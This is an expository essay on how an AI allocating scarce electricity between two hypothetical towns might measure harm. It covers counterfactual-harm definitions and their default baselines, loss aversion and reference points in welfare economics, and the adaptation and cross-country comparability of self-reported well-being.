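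A common default also has problems. With d at 12, the AI could take 12 hours a day from Northside for no good reason and the formula would record no harm. Richens and colleagues raise this objection with the example of a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings. The winner is still well off, but the thief has surely harmed them. In another of their examples, Bob has $1, Alice steals some of his money by hacking his credit card, and a sympathetic colleague then gives him the same amount. If d is $1, Bob ends up at the default, so the formula records no harm from the theft. Similarly, if a charity's generators replaced every hour that the AI cut from Southside, the formula would not count the harm from the cut.

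The level of the default matters as much as whether everyone shares it. If the modeller set d at 24 hours for everyone, the two cuts would each do 6 units of harm, just as with local defaults. Southside's deprivation would count, but the formula would not treat its loss as more serious than Northside's. To favour Southside in the shortage, a common default has to be low enough that Northside stays above it, or only slightly below it, after the cut.

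### Measuring harm from a default action

Richens and colleagues measure harm by comparing what a person got with what the person would have got under the default action, so they need no fixed level of utility. They count only the cases where the default would have been better, and average over the uncertainty about what would have happened.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so an AI that considered only survival would be indifferent between them. They say doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

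To explain the preference, they suppose that three independent traits determine each patient's outcome. Half would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. The patients who die after Treatment 1 are resistant and would also have died untreated, so with "no treatment" as the default, Treatment 1 harms 0% of patients. The 20% who are allergic die after Treatment 2, but half of them would have recovered without treatment, so Treatment 2 harms 10%.

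For the same two treatments, Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. They set the default utility at being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, because it causes their deaths even if the disease would have killed them later. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, four-fifths (16% of all patients) would have survived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms them. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, and Treatment 1 did not kill them, so it did not harm them.

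Richens and colleagues reply that people normally describe the harms of a medicine by comparison with a placebo. If Treatment 1 works less well than Treatment 2 for some patients, they would call it less beneficial for those patients, not harmful. That is closer to how most people talk about medicines. But Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This objection is serious because half the patients would die without treatment, and an AI that only minimised harm would still choose no treatment over Treatment 2, which saves 80%.

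The objection is less damaging to the decision rule that Richens and colleagues actually propose. Their AI maximises expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treating nobody scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. The AI would leave the patients untreated only if λ were greater than 3.

Richens and colleagues also allow defaults other than doing nothing. If clinical guidelines require Treatment 1 and a doctor neglects to give it, they take Treatment 1 as the default. On their figures, 30% of patients would die untreated but survive with Treatment 1, so the doctor's neglect harms 30%. If a passer-by with no duty of care fails to treat the same patients, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero. The harm differs only because of a prior judgement about who had a duty to help.

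In the two-town example, someone would have to decide which town's power is cut by default. Suppose the engineers chose Southside. One household from each town would have a combined 24 hours whichever town is cut, but moving the cut to Northside would harm each Northside household by 6 hours compared with the default. Any positive λ would therefore lead the AI to cut Southside. If the engineers had made Northside the default, the same rule would lead the AI to cut Northside.

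Later papers keep this structure but change what is compared. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert who uses an AI system with the same expert deciding alone, so the system can do harm only where the expert would have been right without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also measures the harm an AI expects from a decision against a baseline decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions, so it needs no special default. It defines the harm rate as the proportion of individuals who do worse under the action that is better on average. If cutting Northside were slightly better on average than cutting Southside, it would still harm every household in Northside, or half of the total. The harm rate measures what share of households lose, but not how badly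 off they are.

### When the default moves

A default that follows current practice can lead an AI in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, construct an example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have the latent disease.
- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
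- Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse, compared with the current standard of care. Starting from no treatment, they adopt strong antibiotics, because between half and two-thirds of patients would do better on them. They then switch to weak antibiotics, because again between half and two-thirds would do better. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so following the rule at every step has led the doctors to a treatment that harms most patients compared with where they started.

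The circle appears partly because this rule counts how many patients do worse and ignores by how much. It also requires a moving standard. If the default action stayed the same throughout, the rule proposed by Richens and colleagues would give each treatment a single score, and the treatments could be ranked without a circle. A local baseline that follows whatever a population currently has also moves, so an AI could make a series of changes to Southside's supply, each acceptable by the baseline at the time, and leave the town worse off than at the start.

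Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which removes the circle and, like a utilitarian total, needs no baseline. The difficulty is then choosing the utilities. Two scales that put the six possible outcomes in the same order can give opposite rankings of the treatments, one with strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and the other with the reverse.

### From one person to a population

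The simplest way to measure harm to a population is to add up the harm to each person. Beckers and colleagues think this leaves out fairness. They imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One policy harms people at random, and the other harms only poor African-Americans. Most people would feel differently about the two. Beckers and colleagues therefore have the modeller list in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. If a listed group's average harm exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a threshold β, the modeller adds a penalty α to the total.

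Suppose both towns are on the list and β is 2. With local defaults, a six-hour cut in either town does 6,000 units of harm. Harm averages 6 units per household in the town that loses power and 3 across the whole population, so both options incur the penalty and remain tied. If the AI could take three hours from every household in both towns, the total harm would still be 6,000 units, but there would be no disparity. The AI would choose this option, leaving Northside with 21 hours of power and Southside with 3. With a common default of 12 hours, cutting only Northside's power would do no harm and incur no penalty, while sharing the cut would do 3,000 units of harm in Southside.

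The penalty applies to disparities in harm, not in living conditions, so it depends on the default. With local defaults, the average harm on an ordinary day is zero in both towns. The penalty is therefore zero for any α, even though one town has four times as much electricity as the other.

Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to be an interval from d_h to d_b. Outcomes below d_h can be harms, outcomes above d_b can be benefits, and those in between are neither. In their example, guests at a child's birthday party are expected to bring presents costing $15 to $20. A cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and one in the range does neither. This usefully separates harming people from failing to benefit them. For electricity, a common interval of 8 to 16 hours would make Southside's 6 hours a possible harm and Northside's 24 a possible benefit. But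 an AI that considered only harms and benefits would then treat giving a town 8 hours the same as giving it 16, and the modeller would have to justify two baselines instead of one.

What people regard as normal can also affect how much a risk counts. The definition of harm for populations lets the modeller give small probabilities more or less weight than an ordinary average would. Beckers and colleagues use this to explain why people accept the small risk of dying on a drive to the pharmacy but object to an equal risk from a poisonous gas. They suspect that people discount the driving risk because driving is part of a normal life, and that this could be a legitimate preference. In Southside, where power cuts are part of normal life, the same reasoning could lead an AI to discount the risk of a blackout during an operation. A low default would already have reduced the harm it records.

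### Is disagreement about the default a feature?

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* treats room for disagreement over the default, d, as a feature of the definition. People may agree on all the facts but disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, because they choose different defaults. In another example, an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than humans overall misses an operable tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family says that the hospital harmed the patient. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Using the definition, the two sides can see what they are disagreeing about, which they might not see if they argued only over the word "harm".

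Richens and colleagues take the same view of their own default action, and call the ability to choose the comparison "a feature rather than a fault". They are more critical of default utilities, which they think can be hard to choose in advance except by picking whatever number gives the desired answer. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to default actions. In their examples of the doctor and the passer-by, they choose the default that matches what most people would already say about each case.

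The list of alternatives can also be disputed. In another example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer's model contains only two options, hitting the fence or hitting the vehicle, and the second would have been worse for Bob. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. The paper states that its analysis is not meant to resolve this conflict. The same problem could arise in Southside. Even with a common default of 12 hours, leaving the town at 6 counts as a harm only if the modeller has included the option of giving it more.

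A definition that isolates the disagreement is valuable to a court or regulator reviewing a decision afterwards, but an AI that has to divide the power tonight needs a value for the default, d, before it can use the formula. Choosing that value is a moral question that the formula can't answer. Letting each town choose its own default would not settle it. If Northside chose 24 and Southside chose 12, moving six hours to Southside would do 6 units of harm to each Northside household, and refusing to move them would do 6 units to each Southside household.

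Beckers and colleagues leave what determines the default d to future empirical and philosophical work. They cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently in low-value and high-value contexts, even though the possible sums and their probabilities were the same. People may have used a lower default in the low-value context, though Rigoli and colleagues think the context changed the utilities themselves. Either explanation would help an AI predict how Southside's residents will react to a cut, but wouldn't give it a reason to count their 6 hours as enough.

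## Should a loss count for more because people did not expect it?

Designers can choose a baseline for an AI, but the people the AI affects have their own. They feel an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to what they had or expected, which economists call their *reference point*. Disappointment can therefore matter even in a calculation that counts only welfare. How much it should count depends on how strong these feelings are and whether they belong in a measure of welfare at all.

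### From prospect theory to expectations

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss bothers them more than an equal gain pleases them, which is called loss aversion. For example, someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip unless they could win at least $200. In 1991, Kahneman and Tversky extended the theory to choices without risk, such as whether to exchange one good for another.

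Researchers had usually assumed that the reference point was the status quo. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, argue that it is what a person recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will feel a loss, even if she used to earn less. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never expected to go. In most of the experiments that seemed to support the status quo, people probably expected to keep what they had, so both theories predict the same behaviour. The theories differ in Southside if the power company has promised 12 hours of electricity a day from next month. The residents' reference point may then already be 12 hours, although they have never had more than 6.

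A simple version of Kőszegi and Rabin's formula is

welfare = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)),

where c is what the person gets, r is the reference point, and m(c) is the value of the outcome in itself. The function μ adds the feeling of gain or loss. For a gain of size x it is μ(x) = ηx, and for a loss (where x is negative) it is μ(x) = ηλx. The number η sets how much these feelings matter compared with the outcome itself, and λ sets how much more strongly people feel a loss than an equal gain.

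Suppose a person starts at the reference point. One more unit of m adds 1 for the outcome and η for the feeling of gain, or 1 + η altogether. One unit less subtracts 1 + ηλ. The loss weight, which is how many units of gain it takes to offset one unit of loss, is therefore

L = (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η).

If η = 1 and λ = 2, L is 1.5. L is lower than λ because the outcome itself counts equally for gains and losses.

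When people are unsure what they will get, the model compares each outcome with everything that might have happened, weighted by probability. Suppose a household gets 12 hours of power on half its days and none on the others, and never knows which is coming. With m(c) = c and the same values of η and λ, a good day scores 12 + 6 = 18 and a bad day scores 0 − 12 = −12, for an average of 3. A household that expects and gets a steady 6 hours scores 6. Most people would probably agree that the erratic supply is worse, but a measure that counted only average hours would rate the two the same.

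In this model, a gain can outweigh a loss of the same size. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone whose reference level of water is a quart below what she needs to survive. An extra quart would please her much more than losing a quart would upset her, because the extra quart would keep her alive. Likewise, if two more hours of power would let Southside's clinic operate, the value of the power itself could outweigh Northside's aversion to losing it.

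### How strong is loss aversion?

For decades, researchers often used 2.25 for λ. Tversky and Kahneman published that figure in 1992. It was the median for 25 graduate students who chose between lotteries without real stakes. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

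That narrow range describes only the average. In the 2021 working paper by Brown, Imai and colleagues, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, individual estimates ran from 0.04 to 23.46, and the middle half lay between 1.34 and about 2.4. The paper also describes two earlier meta-analyses with lower averages. In one, on gambles that mixed gains with losses, the average was 1.31. In the other, on consumers' choices between brands, it was 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies.

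The figure of 1.955 is closer to the loss weight L than to λ in Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, because most of the estimates behind it come from Kahneman and Tversky's formula, which has no separate term for the value of the outcome itself. Using 1.955 as λ would therefore be a mistake. If L is 1.955 and η is 1, λ is 2.91.

The evidence also gives little basis for comparing populations. Of the 185 studies Brown and colleagues counted, 134 took place in Europe or North America and 8 in Africa, and about half recruited from universities. Most paid in money. An AI that applied the same loss weight to everyone who lost electricity would be relying on a figure drawn largely from students' choices about small sums.

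### Bias or part of welfare?

Loss aversion could affect what people choose without being part of what makes their lives go well. Someone might refuse a good bet because she wrongly expects a loss to be very painful. Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, analyse policies under both views. In effect, they put a switch, π, in front of the feelings of gain and loss:

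welfare = value of the outcome + π × (feeling of gain or loss).

People choose as if π, the weight on loss aversion, were 1. An evaluator who considers loss aversion part of welfare also sets π to 1, while one who considers it a bias sets π to 0.

Psychologists have not settled whether loss aversion reflects real pain or a mistaken prediction of it. In an earlier version of their paper, Reck and Seibold (2023) cite a 2006 study by Kermer and colleagues, which attributed loss aversion to people overestimating how bad a loss will feel. They also cite later work on emotion and the brain suggesting that the pain is real. Even if it is, an evaluator has to decide how much weight it deserves.

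A change in the reference point can affect welfare in two ways. The *direct effect* is a change in how people feel about the same outcome, and it counts only if π = 1. The *behavioural effect* comes from people changing what they choose. It counts if π = 0, because loss aversion was then causing them to make mistakes, which the change may correct. If π = 1, they were already choosing what was best for them, so a small change in behaviour makes almost no difference to their welfare.

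Under fairly mild assumptions, the two effects point in the same direction, so an evaluator can tell whether shifting the reference point is an improvement without deciding whether loss aversion is a bias. The evaluator cannot do this for a change in prices or financial incentives.

Reck and Seibold illustrate this with German workers born in 1946, whose official "normal retirement age" was 65. Workers were about thirty times more likely to retire in the month they reached that age than the pattern at nearby ages would predict, although the pension rules gave them a financial reason to wait. Reck and Seibold attribute this to workers feeling any work beyond the normal age as a loss of leisure. They simulated two reforms that each delayed retirement by an average of 4.5 months. One raised the normal age to 66 without cutting benefits. The other raised the pension bonus for working past 65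 from 6% a year to 10.44%. The table gives the effects in euros per worker.

| Effect | Normal age of 66 | Larger bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pension system's finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
| Workers' consumption | +4,230 | +12,147 |
| Burden of extra work | −2,950 | −2,187 |
| Total if loss aversion is a bias | +7,638 | +8,219 |
| Feeling of loss from working longer | −6,835 | −8,743 |
| Relief from a later reference point | +7,946 | 0 |
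| Total if loss aversion is part of welfare | +8,749 | −523 |

Raising the normal retirement age is beneficial whether loss aversion is a bias or part of welfare. The larger bonus for retiring later looks excellent if loss aversion is a bias, because it leads people to stop retiring too early, but slightly harmful if loss aversion is part of welfare. The best bonus is 20.4% a year on the first view and 7.8% on the second.

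These totals don't show who gains and who loses. Reck and Seibold also simulate a more realistic reform, in which raising the normal age cuts some workers' pensions. The totals stay the same because the cut only moves money from workers to the pension system. But the average worker loses €2,379 under this reform if loss aversion is a bias, and €1,268 if it is part of welfare. They leave distribution to future work, so their method does not address whether one group's disappointment should count against another group's poverty.

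### Raising welfare by lowering expectations

If loss aversion is part of welfare, the largest gain from raising the normal retirement age is the €7,946 of relief. This relief gives workers no extra money or leisure. They feel better about the same retirement because they compare it with a later one.

The same arithmetic gives disturbing results in Southside. Let m(c) = c, η = 1 and λ = 2, and suppose each household receives 6 hours of power. If it expected 12, its welfare is

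6 + 2 × (6 − 12) = −6.

If the household expected the 6 hours it gets, its welfare is 6. Persuading it to expect 6 hours instead of 12 counts as a gain of 12 units, though it supplies no power. The AI would have to supply 4 more hours a day to produce the same gain while the household still expected 12. If the household were persuaded to expect nothing, its 6 hours would feel like a gain and its welfare would be 12, the same as that of a household that expects 12 hours and gets them.

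The problem does not depend on the numbers chosen. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, in their model, a lower reference point makes a person happier with any given outcome. Reck and Seibold find in their *Supplemental Appendix for “The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence”* that, with this kind of formula and π = 1, the best reference point for an individual is the lowest one possible.

Southside's households get whatever the AI sends them, so lowering their expectations doesn't change their behaviour. The gain is 12 units if disappointment is part of welfare and zero if it isn't (π = 0). The two views agree about the German reform mainly because workers there could respond to a new reference point by retiring later.

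Reck and Seibold recognise that their simplest model, taken literally, would recommend setting the normal retirement age as high as possible. One reason not to is that workers may have expectations about their income as well as their leisure. A higher normal age leads them to expect more income, so those who retire early feel poorer. With this effect included, raising the age to 66 still gains €7,630 per worker if loss aversion is a bias, but only €2,713 if it is part of welfare. Reck and Seibold also doubt that people would believe an extremely high official age. Disbelief offers less protection in Southside, where residents have every reason to believe an announcement that they will not get more power.

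Kőszegi and Rabin's later model, in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2008), offers a partial answer. In it, people are affected immediately when their beliefs about the future change, and bad news hurts more than good news pleases. Telling Southside that the promised 12 hours will never come would then be painful in itself. But the announcement would hurt people once, while the gain from low expectations could recur every day, and children who grow up expecting 6 hours would never receive the bad news. An AI that maximised this kind of welfare would still have a reason to stop poor people from forming hopes it did not intend to meet.

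### What people would pay and what they would accept

Reference points also matter in cost-benefit analysis, in which economists put a money value on gains and losses. They can ask what someone would pay to obtain a thing (*willingness to pay*) or what the person would accept to give it up (*willingness to accept*). Loss aversion can make these amounts very different. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues found that people valued a coffee mug more if the experimenters had told them it was already theirs. Economists call this tendency the endowment effect.

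Some of the gap between selling and buying prices could come from buyers' reluctance to part with money. Experimenters have tested this by also asking people how much money would be as good as getting the object for free. Reck and Seibold report that this amount tends to be closer to the buying price than to the selling price, so reluctance to lose the object seems to account for most of the gap.

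Suppose every household in both towns would pay $2 for an hour of power it does not expect, and would demand $3 to give up an hour it does expect. An analyst must decide whether to move one hour from a Northside household to a Southside one. If Northside is entitled to the hour, its household would demand $3 and Southside's would offer only $2, so the hour stays. If Southside is entitled to the hour and has come to count on it, its household would demand $3 and Northside's would offer only $2, so the hour moves. The result depends on who is entitled to the hour, so the analyst has to settle that before asking anyone for a price.

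The choice of question matters even more if Southside is poorer, because a lack of money limits how much a household can offer to pay but not how much compensation it can demand. Asking Northside what it would accept and Southside what it would pay would then favour Northside in two ways, through the difference in questions and through Southside's lack of money.

Expectations can also close the gap. Kőszegi and Rabin predict that the endowment effect will disappear among people who expect to trade. A shopkeeper who expects to sell an item doesn't feel its sale as a loss, but does feel the loss of the money if the sale fails. Similarly, Northside households with a contract to sell back an hour on busy evenings might ask for much less than $3. The $3 price reflects what households count on as well as what they would do with the electricity.

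### Do people respect one another's reference points?

People who divide money between strangers appear to make some allowance for what the strangers expect. In *Reference points and redistributive preferences*, Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022) told participants that a coin flip had given one stranger $5 and another $15. The participants could move any whole number of dollars between the two. They were paid the same whatever they did, and the recipients would never learn that someone else had decided the amounts. The researchers told some participants that the recipients already knew their starting sums, and told others that the recipients would learn only the final sums.

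Moving $5 would make the two strangers equal. Participants moved an average of $4.37 when the recipients did not know their starting sums, and $0.79 (18%) less when the recipients did. Most of the difference came from a rise in the share of participants who moved nothing, from about 12% to 25%. Few chose an amount between $0 and $5, perhaps because a small transfer would disappoint the richer stranger and still leave the two unequal.

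For comparison, the experimenters told another group that the starting sums depended on the recipients' answers to questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. This reduced transfers by $1.81, so respect for expectations had slightly less than half the effect of respect for merit.

The result is fairly solid but not overwhelming. It comes from 2,194 participants in ten sessions, most of whom made hypothetical choices, and the effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level in four of the sessions. Participants might also have seen telling someone about $15 as a promise. When the recipients had been warned that their sums could change, the effect was somewhat smaller and fell just short of significance. It is also unclear why participants differed. The first version of the study, Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko's *Reference Points and Redistributive Preferences* (2015),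 suggested that they were projecting their own loss aversion onto the recipients. But in the 2022 version, participants with stronger loss aversion did not show a stronger effect.

Charité and colleagues also asked what tax rate a manager should pay after a corporate takeover had doubled his salary to $250,000. Across this story and a similar one about a lottery winner, participants chose a rate 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower if the good luck had come five years ago rather than this year. They may have thought the manager was used to the money, but they may also have assumed that he had bought a large house or earned his salary by staying with the firm.

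Even when the recipients knew their starting sums, about three-quarters of participants moved some money, and most of those who did made the sums equal. They seem to regard disappointment as a harm that equality can outweigh. Their behaviour is evidence of what people find fair, but it does not show that they are right. An AI trained on human judgements may well learn the same tendency.

### When should disappointment count?

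The best argument for counting disappointed expectations is that they cause real distress. A utilitarian who counts a Southside child's fear of the dark cannot consistently ignore a Northside pensioner's anxiety during a blackout because the pensioner is used to reliable power. People also make plans around what they expect. A Northside family may have bought a freezer or an electric medical device because the power has never failed, and a sudden cut could put them in danger that a family that never relied on the grid would not face.

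However, disrupted plans do not require a special weight for losses. Spoiled food and a medical emergency make the outcome itself worse, so they already belong in m(c). An AI can count them by looking at what happens to each household, without adding a penalty for the feeling of falling short. Looking at each household also makes the comparison fairer, since the AI can see what Southside's families have gone without because they could never plan on having power.

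The remaining consideration is disappointment itself, but giving it full weight protects privilege. People who have had more lose more, by their own standards, when someone else gets a share, so a large enough loss weight can justify leaving great inequality in place. Charité and colleagues cite the economist Gunnar Myrdal's study of race relations in the American South in the 1940s. White Southerners told him that Black people were used to living on little, and that people who had seen better days suffered more from poverty. Myrdal found that even educated people relied on this argument in private, though it seldom appeared in respectable publications.

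Charité and colleagues also observe that the argument has an implausible implication. If adults' reference points depend on how they grew up, someone who grows up rich and becomes poor may lose more welfare than someone who grows up poor and becomes rich gains. It would then seem better to keep families in their current economic position than to allow social mobility.

The case for protecting Northside weakens further over time. With the numbers used above, an unexpected cut from 24 hours to 22 lowers a Northside household's welfare from 24 to 18. Once the household expects 22 hours, its welfare is 22, because 4 of the 6 units lost were disappointment, which disappears as expectations adjust. Charité and colleagues add that if reference points grow stronger the longer people enjoy an advantage, a planner who gives those reference points full weight has a reason to redistribute from the better-off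 early.

Disappointment should therefore influence how an AI makes a change more than what each town ends up with. It is a good reason to warn Northside in advance or to phase in a cut, and breaking a promise may be wrong for reasons beyond disappointment. But disappointment is a poor reason to leave Southside with 6 hours indefinitely, because the shortage would outlast it. An AI also should not treat Southside's low expectations as a gain in welfare. Warning people about a cut that is justified on other grounds spares them a shock, but teaching them to expect less so that their welfare score rises leaves them with the same 6 hours.

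## How far do people adapt to hardship, and can their answers be compared across countries?

Suppose two towns, Northside and Southside, are alike except that Northside has 18 more hours of electricity a day. When a survey asks residents to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, the average answer is 7 in both towns. An AI that treated these answers as measures of welfare would conclude that the extra electricity leaves Northside's residents no better off.

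People in Southside could give such a contented answer for several reasons. They may have adapted emotionally, so that they feel as good as people in Northside do. They may feel worse but use the scale differently, rating a life 7 that people in Northside would rate 4. Or they may not know what is wrong or what is possible, like someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure who says their health is good.

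The explanation affects the choice of baseline. If feelings recover, a hedonist has some reason to measure harm from what each town is used to. If the towns only use the scale differently, Southside's welfare is lower than Northside's, and the AI has to correct the numbers before it compares them. If people don't know what they lack, their answers may describe their feelings accurately and still be poor evidence about their health or opportunities. Even accurate measurements wouldn't settle the moral question of whether an AI should respect preferences that people formed under deprivation.

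### Do feelings recover?

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of feelings to return towards their earlier level after a good or bad change. In a 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues, people paralysed in accidents rated themselves significantly less happy than a comparison group did, although their average was above the midpoint of the scale. Popular accounts often illustrate adaptation with this study, claiming it showed that such people soon become as happy as anyone else, but Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that it did not find this. They also cite later work by Oswald and Powdthavee, which found only partial adaptation to disability.

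Brickman and colleagues compared different people at one time, so they could not track how anyone's feelings had changed. Panel studies can, because they question the same people year after year. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany from 1985 to 2012. People were less satisfied with their lives when they were poor, and the deeper their poverty, the less satisfied they were. There was little evidence that they adapted. An earlier analysis of 42,500 people (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2013) found that people who had once been poor reported lower satisfaction even after they had escaped poverty. For the same number of spells in poverty, people were less satisfied if the spells were consecutive.

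These results are strong evidence against the idea that poverty stops hurting once people are used to it, but they are weaker evidence about Southside. A panel study can detect adaptation only when people's circumstances change. Many of the Germans who fell into poverty could remember something better, unlike a Southside family that has never had more than 6 hours of power.

Evidence about gains is harder to interpret. Prati and Senik discuss a 2015 study by Stillman and colleagues, who compared successful and unsuccessful applicants in a lottery for migration to New Zealand. Because the selection was random, the two groups should otherwise have been similar. The winners' real incomes rose significantly, and they said they were better placed than before they moved, yet they did not report greater well-being. They may have got used to prosperity, or they may have felt better but judged their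 lives more strictly after seeing how well people can live. Stillman and colleagues preferred the second explanation.

### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

Amartya Sen gave the best-known example of self-reported health running opposite to actual health. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes his observation that Kerala had the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state but also, by a wide margin, the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where lives were short and medical facilities were very poor, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported even higher rates of the same illnesses than Keralites. An AI that allocated doctors among these three places by self-reported illness would put the United States first and Bihar last.

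*Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017), a history of these surveys, shows the same pattern over the years, with Kerala's morbidity rate far above the national average and Bihar's far below it. Kerala's rate rose from 112 per 1,000 people in 1995 to 294 in 2018, while the national rate rose from 56 to 79, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*.

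Part of this gap could be real. People who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases, so a long-lived population may contain more sick people at any moment. But many people in India also cannot report high blood pressure because nobody has measured it. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared self-reports with diagnostic tests on the same individuals and found that the self-reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. People also seem to judge their health by different standards. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, found that region affected how elderly women rated their health even after taking objective signs of illness and disability into account.

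Correcting for different standards would help when people rate the same level of health differently, but not when they don't know they have a condition, such as high blood pressure, that takes a test to detect.

### Using the same examples to compare standards

King and colleagues developed a way to detect different standards by having everyone rate the same imaginary people, described in short *anchoring vignettes*. They tried it on political efficacy, which is how much say people feel they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. Each vignette describes someone without clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is about to win. Jane could vote for an opposition party that has made the same promise, but she thinks voting would be pointless because the government is certain to win. Moses cannot vote, feels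 that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

Respondents first rate how much say they have, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and then rate each imaginary person on the same scale. Moses's situation is the same for every respondent, so if one gives him "little say" and another gives him "some say", they are using the words differently. The simplest correction is to replace each respondent's self-rating with its position relative to their ratings of the three imaginary people. A respondent scores 1 if they rate themselves below Moses, 2 if level with him, 3 if between Moses and Jane, and so on up to 7 if above Alison.

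This works only under two assumptions. Respondents must apply the same standard to themselves as to the imaginary people in the vignettes, which King and colleagues call response consistency. All respondents must also understand each vignette in the same way, apart from random error, an assumption called vignette equivalence.

King and colleagues surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. In their uncorrected answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexican respondents did, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. The ranking reversed when the study corrected for how each respondent rated the political influence of fictional people. Among the Chinese respondents, 40% rated their own influence below that of Moses, a fictional man who cannot vote and feels that no one in government cares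 about his problem. The study had no independent measure of political influence to check these results against, and the provinces did not formally represent either country, but the corrected ranking is much easier to believe.

For people who answer on a continuous scale, King and colleagues give a formula that shows the logic. If y is a person's rating of themselves, and z₁ and z₂ are their ratings of a worse-off and a better-off vignette, the corrected score is

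(y − z₁)/(z₂ − z₁).

Suppose the vignettes describe one household with 4 hours of power a day and another with 20. A Southside resident and a Northside resident both rate their own supply at 6 out of 10. The Southside resident rates the two households 5 and 10, which gives a corrected score of (6 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.2. The Northside resident rates them 0 and 5, which gives a corrected score of (6 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 1.2. The residents' supplies therefore differ greatly, even though they gave them the same rating.

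The economist Angus Deaton and others doubt that people in different circumstances read vignettes the same way. Respondents may differ in how much they sympathise with the imaginary person, or fill in missing details from their own lives. A Southside reader might picture the household with 4 hours as owning a lamp and a kerosene stove, while a Northside reader pictures a freezer full of spoiled food, so the two would be rating different households. This objection is stronger for life satisfaction than for electricity, because a vignette about a whole life has to leave out far more.

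### How much does correcting the scale change?

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, avoid Deaton's objection by including questions that involve no story. They asked 3,358 online workers to rate things like the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100. The right answer is the same for everyone, so differences in the ratings show how people use the scale. Two numbers described each person's scale use well. The *shifter* is how high their ratings tend to be, and the *stretcher* is how much of the scale they use.

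Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in how people use rating scales appears whatever the question is about. Ratings of circles can therefore partly correct ratings of happiness. Correcting for habits specific to questions about life satisfaction would still require vignettes about life satisfaction, to which Deaton's objection applies.

The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with respondents' demographic characteristics. But measured inequality in well-being fell by more than half once Benjamin and colleagues removed both scale use and random errors in answering. So within one population, a researcher can often compare groups' average satisfaction without correcting for scale use, but will exaggerate how far apart people are. Standards may differ more between countries, which Benjamin and colleagues did not compare. They cite a finding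 that a country's average answers about well-being are related to the pass mark in its schools, presumably because both reflect local grading habits.

An average also treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. In new experiments reported in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found that the steps people use are only slightly unequal. They then reproduced about 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on well-being and calculated how unequal the steps would have to be to overturn each result. A plausible amount of inequality between steps could reverse the direction of about a quarter of the estimates, and precise estimates were much less vulnerable to reversal than imprecise ones.

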